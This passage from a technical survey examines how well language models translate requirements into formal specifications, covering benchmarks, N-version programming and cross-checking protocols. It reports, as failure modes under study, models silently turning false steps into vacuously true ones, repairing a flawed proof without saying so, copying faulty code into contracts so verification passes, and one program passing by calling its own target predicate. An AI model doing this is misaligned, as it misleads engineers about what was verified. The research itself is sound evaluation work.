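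The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer and must handle every polynomial on an infinite list. It does not cover a translator that may reply "first prove that n_e exists". Similarly, the halting problem rules out a perfect program verifier, but engineers still verify programs with tools that sometimes return "unknown".

The ambiguity in the theorem is also unusual, because the difficulty in the textbook's remark is arithmetic. Engineers might find out what the railway meant by "open" by asking the railway, but they could not compute it. Safety engineers can therefore learn little from the theorem about how hard their own requirements are to translate.

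Engineering requirements usually avoid the arithmetic trap as well, because they range over limited sets. If a specification mentions "the lowest-numbered open door" on a train with 32 doors, a solver can immediately detect that no such door exists when all are closed. A program can also determine whether two formulas about a finite-state controller agree. For functions without memory, Shashank proves that if two simple readings each refer back at most d calls, any disagreement between them appears within d + 1 calls.

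A restricted language can also help. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) describes a way to write specifications in English inside a proof assistant, using a grammar and a lexicon. If the lexicon gives "open" one fixed meaning, the railway can check that meaning once instead of in every sentence. The entry could still be wrong, and the error would affect every requirement that uses the word.

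The paper by Bastounis and colleagues includes a Lean file that shows how a valid proof can support a false claim. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so n_e, the least n without a solution, does not exist. Lean still accepts a translation of the textbook's remark, because the library function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A formal specification of a driver's display that names the lowest-numbered open door could fail in the same way, by naming door 0 when every door is closed. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a proof that the set is not empty wherever a specification uses such a function.

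A machine-checked proof can differ from the written proof it accompanies. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow states an estimate that uses four extra derivatives, while the closest statement in its Lean proof uses five. Lean still confirms the theorem. In a simpler test, a user gave ChatGPT a true inequality with a faulty proof, and the model returned a correct Lean proof that repaired the fault without mentioning it. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) describes comparing whole arguments as substantially harder than comparing statements. The difference matters less for a train's door controller, because the passengers' safety depends on the theorem, not on how it was proved. It would matter if an assurance case included the faulty argument and an engineer reused it for the next train.

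### Why agreement between authors is weak evidence

An obvious defence against mistranslation is to have two people, or two language models, translate each requirement separately and compare the results. Software engineers have tried a similar idea on whole programs, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

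In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Over a million random tests, 23 of the versions gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

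Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. An earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in Knight and Leveson's specification, and in their opinion none of the common faults came from it. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. If programmers make the same mistakes even when they understand the specification, an ambiguous one will probably lead to more shared mistakes. Later papers sometimes misreport the cause of these faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), for example, says that the experiment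 traced joint failures partly to shared readings of an ambiguous specification.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language models. They kept 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Changing the model or the programming language did not remove the shared failures.

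Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the 387 comes from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group can usually outvote. Voting cannot correct an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability the most critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion hours. That is more than a million years, which is too long to check by testing.

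Two authors who translate the same requirements into formal statements can make the same mistakes even if they never talk to each other. Suppose that each author misreads 20% of sentences, and that each sentence has only one tempting wrong reading. If every sentence is equally hard, both authors misread 4% of them. But if a fifth of the sentences are misleading, each author might misread 80% of those and only 5% of the rest. Each author's overall error rate is still 20%, but both now misread about 13% of the sentences. About 15% of the translations on which they agree are then wrong, compared with 6% when every sentence is equally hard, so checking that two translations agree improves only slightly on a single author's 20% error rate.

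In one of Shashank's trials, two separate translators and three code-writing models all misread the same rule about a gift card, and the protocol certified the faulty code. A third translator from the same model family might well have misread it too. The person who wrote the rule could have caught the mistake by looking at one purchase.

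## Experiments on formal properties written by language models

Several groups have measured how often language models lose meaning when they write formal specifications, a risk that Kleppmann considers manageable. Their test material ranges from flight software to textbook mathematics and programming contests. The groups use very different methods to judge whether a specification is correct, and the choice of method greatly affects the scores.

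### Requirements for flight software

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to safety engineering. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, they paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, and called the combination SpecVerify. They tested it on nine aerospace control systems from a Lockheed Martin benchmark, with 58 requirements in total. For each requirement, Claude received the English text and the matching C code, wrote a semi-formal version of the requirement and turned that into assertions for ESBMC to check. They compared the results with those of NASA's CoCoSim, whose users first restate each requirement in structured English and link its terms to variables by hand.

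SpecVerify and CoCoSim each settled 27 of the 58 requirements. The abstract calls this 46.5% verification accuracy, but the figure measures how often the tools reached a verdict. The solver ran out of time on most of the others. Nearly half of the 27 come from one system, an autopilot state machine whose 13 requirements served as training cases for every tool. On the other eight systems, each tool settled 14 of 45.

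Comparing Claude's properties with the ones people had written for CoCoSim is a better way to measure translation. Wang and colleagues did this by hand and found 46 of the 58 (79%) logically equivalent. Some of the other 12 are not errors, because CoCoSim's users had been unable to express four of the requirements, which left nothing to compare.

In one problem case, a system reads the same signal from three sensors. The requirements document called any difference between the three values a "miscompare", but if one sensor disagrees with the other two, the code uses the majority value and marks the odd sensor as faulty. Claude translated the document as written, and SpecVerify gave no warning that the document and the code differed. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the document. A checker may report a failure in such a case, but an engineer still has to work out that the requirement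 is at fault.

In another case, CoCoSim's users had assumed that the aircraft weighs more than zero. The document never states this, and Claude did not add it. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot improve or extend a requirement, but a couple of missing assumptions by one old model are weak evidence for that. It is also unclear whether a model should add assumptions without telling anyone, since reviewers can only object to assumptions they know about.

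ESBMC also found a fault that CoCoSim had missed because CoCoSim calculated with exact fractions. The sensor code finds the middle of three values by taking the one closest to their average, which always works in exact arithmetic but can fail with the limited precision computers use. If one sensor reports about 1.8 × 10²⁴ and the others report 2 and almost 0, the two small values are lost to rounding when the three are added. Both then appear equally far from the average, and the code picks the smallest value instead of the middle one. No working sensor would report 10²⁴, but the code is meant to handle sensors that have failed.

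The programs in this experiment were only 41 to 251 lines long, and the researchers judged equivalence themselves. Claude also saw the code while it wrote the properties, which can lead a language model to describe what the code does instead of what the requirement specifies. A later experiment on C programs measured how often this happens.

### Models of systems that already exist

Engineers may also want a formal model of software already running, so a model checker can search it for failures. *SysMoBench* (Cheng et al., 2026) tests whether language models can write such a formal model in TLA+. The benchmark has eleven systems, including Etcd and ZooKeeper, which keep data consistent across a group of servers.

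*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026), an article for SIGOPS, a professional society's operating systems group, describes what led its authors to develop the benchmark. They had asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd's version of Raft, a published method for keeping copies of a log identical on several servers. The result parsed, ran in the model checker and looked polished, but it was the model from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd.

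SysMoBench therefore tests each formal model in four ways. It checks whether the model parses, whether the model checker can run it, whether it agrees with recorded runs of the real system, and whether it satisfies key safety and liveness properties. For the third test, SysMoBench splits each recorded run into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. The model checker then determines whether the formal model allows each step. SysMoBench calls this score conformance, but it measures a kind of fidelity, because the test checks the formal model against the code.

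When the developers tested eleven newer language models, most scored close to 100% on syntax. Scores for running the formal model ranged from 30% to 92%. The average was about 46% on recorded steps and 41% on the required properties, where the weakest language model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%. The language models had little trouble with simple locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems.

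Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper's leader election stores votes incorrectly. A real ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each of the other servers, but the model collects votes in a set and never removes the old ones. If server 2 votes for server 1 and later changes its vote to server 3, the real server holds one vote from server 2 and the model holds two. A later count of votes in the model can therefore reach a result that never occurs in practice.

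The formal model also blocked any message from a later election round than the server's own. The real code raises the server's round number to match and then accepts the message, which happens in every election. This second error is probably more dangerous for a safety engineer, because a model checker cannot find a failure in behaviour that the model leaves out, whereas extra behaviour tends to cause false alarms.

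In one test, the recorded runs never exercised a particular lock operation, so the benchmark could not score it. The step test would also pass a formal model that allowed every conceivable step, and only checking the required properties would expose the problem.

The 46% average is for language models used on their own, and agents already do much better. According to SIGOPS, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can read a repository, decide what to model and do the whole job. Specula, an agent specialised in TLA+, gets full scores for recorded steps and required properties on all the current tasks. The same team built Specula and the benchmark, so systems chosen by someone else would be a better test of Specula.

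### False statements that become true in translation

An engineer might have a language model translate a safety argument into Lean to find errors in its calculations. Lean can reveal a false calculation only if the translated version is false too. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators preserve errors.

One experiment used 12,784 reasoning steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as error-free. A language model altered each step slightly to make it false, and eight systems translated both versions into Lean. An automatic prover then tried to prove and to refute each translation. If a false step became a provable statement, the system that translated it had silently corrected the error.

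In one example, the original step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and involves the number 45. A step of this form would be "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45", which is true because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The altered version has 51 in place of 45, which makes it false. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, handled the two versions differently:

1. For the true version, Kimina declared x to be a real number. This is correct, since the x that satisfies 3ˣ = 5 is about 1.46.
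2. For the false version, it declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on).
3. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3ˣ is never 5.
4. A statement that begins "if 3ˣ = 5" is now true whatever follows, because its condition never holds. Lean accepts a proof of it.

The formula still contains the wrong number, so a reader who compares it with the original text will see a match. The change to the type of x is easy to overlook, and it makes the proof vacuous.

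All four specialised translators often corrected false steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, also corrected the most false ones on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that these corrections are a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Four general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, corrected false steps less often. They are also much larger than the specialised translators, so training may not explain the whole difference.

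The method needs no human translations for comparison. Its main assumption, that the altered steps are false, held up well. Three language models judged that 97.8% of them were false, and people mostly agreed in a sample of 219. But the method finds only errors that change whether a statement is true. As Cornish and colleagues point out, a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every true step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score. A safety team could use the method on the calculations in an assurance case, such as a stopping distance. It would be harder to use on requirements, which are not true or false by themselves.

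### Lean statements that compile

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used an agent to translate 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks, then measured how many translations compiled and how many were also faithful. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, could request a draft from a specialised translator, look up names in Mathlib (Lean's mathematical library) and compile its attempts. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

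Of the agent's translations, 198 (87%) compiled, and 131 (58%) also passed the judges. Three people working blind then reviewed the 67 that compiled but failed the judges. A majority found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful. An expert checked 70 of the accepted statements and agreed with the judges on 67. These audits suggest that about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful.

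Two of the confirmed errors resemble mistakes that an engineer could make:

- **An unused variable.** A condition in the textbook says that a function turns every loop in a region into a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version says that for every loop in the region, some loop of the second kind exists. It never connects the two loops, so a loop that stays at one point always satisfies it. A requirement that "for every fault there is a safe response" could go wrong in the same way, if any safe response to any fault would satisfy the formula.
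- **A default value.** The textbook says that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in Lean, but it does not contain the identity. This is the same kind of trap as the library function that returns 0 for the least element of an empty set.

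Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with every combination of its three tools. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which 45 passed the judges. With only compiler feedback added, 203 compiled and 127 passed. Feedback nearly tripled the number that passed, but the number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. A repair loop that stops once a statement compiles would have accepted all 76.

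Newer models have produced different results. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the sole judge, passed 83% for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2, and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the rest to errors by the judge. In nine cases, a Lean proof supports this directly by showing that two statements are equivalent even though GPT-5.2 gave them different verdicts.

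The number of errors may be somewhat higher than four, because the same review process had missed about one error in six when tested against people's verdicts, Claude was reviewing some of its own work, and nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training, since the sources are public. Even so, four is far fewer than the earlier agent's 54 errors.

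Zhang and colleagues explain why an old judge becomes a poor measure of better translators. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose that m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% of the translations are unfaithful, the figure falls to 8%, and anyone reviewing the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms.

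### Contracts for programs that may be wrong

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model does when the code it is given contradicts the requirement, a question SpecVerify's results leave open. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each program and a prose description of the problem, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked them to write a contract for Frama-C, a deductive verifier for C.

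If the program is wrong and the contract is faithful, verification must fail, because the program does not do what the contract demands. A pass on a wrong program therefore means that the contract is at fault. Failure doesn't show that the contract is right, since a mistaken contract can fail too. Wang, Chen and colleagues sort the contracts into four classes. In this made-up example, the program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but always returns a:

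| Class | Contract | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The result is a or b, and neither number is larger than it | Fails, as it should |
| Wrong | The result is a + b | Fails, for a bad reason |
| Weak | The result is a or b | Passes |
| Misled | The result is a | Passes |

A contract gives false assurance when it leaves out the part of the requirement that the program breaks (a weak contract) or copies the program's mistake (a misled contract).

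To classify thousands of contracts automatically, the researchers turned each one into checks that ran alongside the program on up to 40 contest tests. These are the results for the 903 wrong programs:

| Contract | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
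| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Does not parse | 176 | 413 | 390 |

GPT-5.5 wrote far more contracts that parsed than the other two models, but hardly more correct ones. Its real share of correct contracts is probably higher than 26%, because many of its contracts were too complex for the automatic test. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 contracts correct and 7 passed the automatic test. However, a contract can pass even if it accepts more than half of the program's wrong outputs, and the published criteria don't limit how many right outputs it may reject. All three models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which probably lowered their scores.

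The count of wrong programs that passed is more reliable because it comes directly from Frama-C. It is 33 for GPT-5.5, 83 for GPT-5.4-mini and 69 for DeepSeek-v4-pro. GPT-5.5's count is under 4% of the wrong programs, and most of its failures were contracts that followed the faulty code.

The results for the 500 correct programs help to explain why copying is tempting. GPT-5.5's contracts passed verification for 37% of these programs when it saw only the code, and for 25% when it also saw the requirement. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by a ring at each stage. The requirement describes the growth, so GPT-5.5 wrote a contract that defines each size from the previous one:

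cells(1) = 1, and cells(n) = cells(n − 1) + 4(n − 1).

The program calculates the answer directly as 2n(n − 1) + 1. The two agree for every n, but proving this requires induction, which Frama-C's automatic solvers could not do. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the program's formula into the contract, and the proof succeeded at once. That proof shows only that the program computes the formula in its code, so it would have succeeded even if the formula had been wrong.

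Repeated revision helped only a little with wrong programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a loop in which a language model judges whether the contract matches the requirement. The loop can stop even when verification fails. They first had each model reason about the requirement alone, which raised the number of correct contracts GPT-5.5 wrote for wrong programs from 235 to 256. Revision with feedback from Frama-C then reduced that number to 251. On correct programs, revision increased the number of GPT-5.5's contracts that passed from 110 to 166.

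### An informal method that did better

Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the contracts with HoarePrompt, which uses no proof checker. In HoarePrompt, a language model describes in ordinary prose what is true after each part of the program, then decides whether the program meets the requirement. HoarePrompt was far better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but the published comparison understates how well the formal method performed.

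The published scores are for balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong programs, for which guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 with HoarePrompt and 0.26 with contracts. A score so far below guessing is suspicious, and the reason is in the counting. When Frama-C rejected a wrong program, this counted as a success only if the contract also fell into the correct class. An engineer who wants to know whether to trust a program would count any rejection of a wrong program as a success. The table uses that rule, with the contract figures recalculated from the published counts:

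| Method and model | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoarePrompt, GPT-5.5 | 88% | 6% | 0.91 |
| HoarePrompt, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 79% | 25% | 0.77 |
| HoarePrompt, GPT-5.4-mini | 61% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Contracts, GPT-5.5 | 25% | 4% | 0.61 |
| Contracts, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 16% | 8% | 0.54 |
| Contracts, GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 9% | 0.53 |

The comparison between the two sets of rows is inexact because HoarePrompt is expensive and ran on only 557 of the programs, while the contract figures match the full 1,403. For every model, contracts let through fewer wrong programs than HoarePrompt does, but only because they let through so few programs overall. If half of a project's programs were right, about 87% of those that pass with GPT-5.5's contracts would be right, compared with about 93% of those that HoarePrompt accepts.

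So in this experiment, a formal proof was weaker evidence that a program met its prose requirement than a language model's verdict was. The proofs were presumably valid, and the uncertainty came from the contracts. A person can remove much of that uncertainty by reading the contract, though nobody did so in this experiment. HoarePrompt's verdict includes no formal statement that a person could read in the same way.

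### Missing conditions in Rust specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing specifications without an accompanying program. For each of 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces, each model had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The models worked as agents with access to Verus, its documentation and a few sample tests, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

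A problem counted as solved only if the model's specification accepted every valid input and right answer in a hidden set of tests, and rejected every invalid input and wrong answer. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open models solved only 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile.

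The tests that a specification should reject made a large difference. If Agarwal and colleagues had only tested whether specifications accept what they should, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. On almost a fifth of the problems, then, its specification accepted everything right and also something wrong. The failures include several kinds of missing condition:

- **An input assumption.** One problem gives n rectangles, promises that at least n − 1 of them share a point, and asks for such a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both checked the coordinates of each rectangle but left out the promise. Their preconditions accepted three rectangles stacked with gaps between them, for which no answer exists.
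- **A condition that is too weak.** Another problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers are not both even, so its postcondition accepts 3 and 6.
- **A condition that nothing uses.** A third problem asks for the rectangle that makes a certain ratio as small as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function to compare these ratios, but its postcondition never calls it. Any rectangle made from the available sticks would pass.

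Without the promise about the rectangles, nobody can prove even a correct program, because the specification requires the program to find a point that may not exist. This wastes effort but doesn't certify anything false, whereas the two weak postconditions could give false assurance. The unused function is particularly likely to mislead a reviewer, who sees the right comparison in the file and may not check whether anything uses it.

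Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 problems that it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153 of them. The difficulty of the problems therefore does not fully explain the models' failures. GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent over three runs, specifying 76% of the problems correctly at least once but only 35% every time.

GPT-5.3-Codex then judged its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests, or about a quarter, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. A different model might have been a better judge, but many teams will first try asking the model that wrote the specifications to check them.

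### Comparing the scores

In every experiment that reports both, more specifications parsed or compiled than had the right meaning. The gap varies widely, and on the textbook statements it almost disappears with the newest models once the judge's errors are removed. Models also still fail to write valid syntax in some languages, as the C contracts show. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found the same problem with VeriFast, a verifier that tracks how programs use memory. The study counted 1,652 errors in 354 functions that had failed verification, and many of the specifications did not compile. TLA+ and Lean statements may be easier because models have seen more examples of them, or because the statements need less detail about memory and loops.

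The percentages themselves do not belong on one scale. The main differences are in what the researchers compared the specifications with and what they counted:

| Experiment | Compared with | Unit of the main score |
|---|---|---|
| SpecVerify | Properties written by people | Requirements |
| SysMoBench | Recorded runs of the real system | Average score over steps |
| FaithformBench | The known truth or falsehood of each step | Steps, as a minimum error rate |
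| Lean statements | Verdicts of language models, audited by people | Statements |
| C contracts | Verification and contest tests | Programs |
| Verus specifications | Contest tests and hacks | Problems with no failed test |

SysMoBench's 46% is a score that allows partial credit, not the share of formal models that were right. A model of ZooKeeper that gets most actions right and one badly wrong still scores high, although the real system may fail at that one action. The Verus experiment is much stricter, because a single wrong verdict on a test fails the whole specification.

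Even the two experiments on contest problems cannot be used to compare C with Rust, because their conditions differed too much. GPT-5.5, which reached 26%, worked without tools or reasoning. It saw a faulty program and also had to supply details for the proof, such as loop invariants. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 77.8%, worked as an agent that could test its drafts. It saw no program and did not have to prove anything about an implementation.

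*VerusEval* (2026) uses proofs instead of tests to compare a generated contract with a reference contract. Verus tries to prove that each contract implies the other. If both proofs succeed, the contracts agree on every input, not just on tested ones. But someone has to write the reference contract first, and if it contains a mistake, a generated contract must contain the same mistake to be counted as correct.

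Of these experiments, only SpecVerify used requirements from a safety-related system. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that contest problems are usually more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements. Contest problems also come with hundreds of tests and an agreed right answer, which make scoring possible, but the care robot's stopping requirement has neither. A safety team could still reuse the design of the C experiment by planting known faults in its own code, asking a language model for the contracts and counting how many of the faulty versions pass.

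## Trials of methods for catching wrong translations

The error rates in these experiments are too high for engineers to accept a formalisation unread, but reading every formula takes expert time. Several groups have tested ways to flag doubtful formulas automatically. These methods can miss wrong translations or flag correct ones, and checking the false alarms takes up some of the time the methods were meant to save.

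### Back-translation without the requirement

A reader who has just seen the words "remove the front element" expects the formula below them to say that, and may not notice if it doesn't. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a tool that keeps the two apart:

1. One language model reads the formal text and writes in plain English what it guarantees. It never sees the requirement.
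2. A second model, the judge, compares this English with the requirement and names any difference. It never sees the formal text.

In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The Dafny contract specifies the result as `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. The first model described this as every element except the last, and the judge flagged the contract for removing the wrong end.

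The benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each matching a requirement with a formal text. Of the formal texts, 362 are Dafny contracts from textbook programs, and the rest are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq statements of mathematics competition problems. Most of the wrong pairs are correct pairs with an error introduced on one side. Almost a third of all the pairs contain a harmless rewrite, such as an added double negation. Without these, a judge could score well just by noticing which texts had been edited.

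With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the wrong Dafny pairs and disputed about 8% of the right ones. In Lean it caught 88% and disputed 13%. In Rocq it disputed 22% of the right pairs, the highest rate of the four languages. Averaging its success rates on right and wrong pairs gives 93% for Dafny, 91% for Isabelle and 88% for Lean and Rocq. The Isabelle and Rocq scores are inflated because most of the wrong statements in those languages are simple negations of the right ones.

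Suppose that 50 of a project's 1,000 Dafny contracts are wrong. At these rates, claimcheck would flag 47 of the wrong ones and about 79 correct ones. An engineer would read about 126 contracts instead of 1,000, and three wrong ones would go unflagged. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, and the benchmark contains only single contracts and theorem statements.

Hiding the requirement from the first model helps. When Amster and colleagues let that model see the requirement, claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the wrong pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4 to 6 points lower on average when it compared the requirement and the formal text in a single call, even with the same hints about harmless rewrites and common errors.

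The advantage of back-translation mostly disappears with a better judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 92% to 96% in a single call with the hints, and adding a back-translation changed its score by less than a percentage point. That test used a version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal text. With Claude, this version did worse than the blind one, so the blind version might have gained a little more with Gemini. Even if strong judges don't need the back-translation, it still gives a railway engineer who can't read temporal logic an English version to read.

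### The round trip

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a solver to make the comparison:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the rule.
3. It translates that English into a second formula, without seeing the rule or the first formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

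The trial used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The formulas for each legal code used a fixed vocabulary, with terms such as "vehicle v is on roadway r at time t", so the solver could compare them. Without repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the code.

When the formulas differ, a repair step asks a model which translation went wrong first, then redoes that translation and any later ones, up to three times. This raised the share of equivalent pairs to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 picked the first translation almost every time. When Claude made this choice and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the share rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

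These percentages measure whether two formulas agree, and repair seems to have improved fidelity to the rules much less. Amrollahi and colleagues also used a small language model to compare each rule with its English back-translation. Across their four main runs, repair raised the number of equivalent pairs of formulas from 258 to 378 out of 453, but the number of back-translations that contradicted the rule or seemed unrelated to it fell only from 86 to 80. The small model is a crude judge of legal text, but the result has a plausible explanation. In more than half of its diagnoses, Claude placed the error in the third translation. Redoing that translation removes a false alarm but leaves the first formula, which is the one an engineer would use, unchanged.

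The round-trip check also misses an error in the first translation whenever the other two translations are accurate. Suppose the model picks the wrong one of the two door formulas, which forbids only openings that begin while the train is moving. An accurate back-translation would be "a closed door stays closed while the train is moving". The third translation starts from that sentence, so it produces the same formula, and the solver confirms that the first and third translations are equivalent.

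One of the researchers, who has formal-methods training, judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. Most of the failures in this sample were therefore false alarms. Errors were more common among the formulas that failed, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The paper warns against using the method's output in safety-critical applications, including safety cases, without independent review by an expert in formal methods.

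### Independent readings

The Formal Context Protocol compares separate translations of the same sentence. For code, Shashank's procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model splits the request into single requirements, each with an exact quotation, and flags ambiguous phrases.
2. Two more models write a formal reading of every requirement. They see neither the program nor each other's work.
3. Solvers search for behaviour that one reading allows and the other forbids, and for inputs on which no output can satisfy every requirement.
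4. The protocol certifies a requirement if the program satisfies both readings, the readings agree, and the requirement has no conflict or flagged phrase. Everything else becomes a question for the author of the request.

Shashank first tried a similar procedure on four small hardware designs with known defects. A method that accepted any design satisfying the assertions written by a language model certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%), while the protocol certified none. The two readings disagreed 45 times, each time because of a real error. They agreed 11 times, and both were wrong in two of those cases, but neither case led to a false certificate.

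This safety requires extensive review. On the correct designs, the protocol accepted only 31 of 104 readings without it. A looser rule accepted 64, but it also certified five violations.

Two readings of a text must be made separately for their agreement to mean anything. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the entry criteria of clinical trials into a Dafny predicate and another write a program to match it. When both models started from the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 programs verified on the first attempt. When each read the original text, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with a second copy of itself on 59% of the documents. Some of that disagreement comes from the prompts, since one copy was told to capture the literal wording and the other the clinical intent. In a run with a weaker model, one program passed by calling the predicate it was supposed to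 match.

### The shopping cart and the gift card

Shashank's ten code tasks each contain a planted contradiction. One request asks for a shop's checkout function. Shipping costs $4.99 but is free from $50, and adding items must never lower the amount charged. Two carts show the problem:

- Goods worth $49.99 cost $49.99 + $4.99 = $54.98.
- Goods worth $50.00 cost $50.00, because shipping is free.

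Raising the price of the goods from $49.99 to $50.00 makes shipping free and lowers the bill by $4.98, so no program can obey both rules. Three Claude models noticed the contradiction, and each resolved it differently. Haiku's program charged $4.98 for shipping at $50.00, which kept the bill at $54.98. Sonnet's program kept the free shipping and let the bill fall. Opus's program reduced the shipping charge just below the threshold, to 2 cents on a $49.98 cart. Each model wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and its program passed all of them.

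Across the ten tasks, relying on the models' tests meant certifying all 33 violations. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests, because a contradictory request forces every program to break some rule, and the model that writes the tests has already chosen which one. The 23% from the hardware trial is more informative.

The protocol found the two conflicting carts in about a minute or less, before any code was written. It then generated questions about which rule should take precedence at $50, whether the $50 is the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent.

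It certified three of the 33 violations, all on the gift-card request, which both readers and all three code-writing models misread in the same way. The card adds a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more, and its balance may not exceed $500. The program must raise an error for a load "that would take it over" that cap. On an empty card, a load of $495.01 is under the cap by itself, so a literal reader would accept it, but the bonus then brings the balance to $500.01. The readers and models all counted the bonus towards the cap and rejected the load, which removed the contradiction between the two rules.

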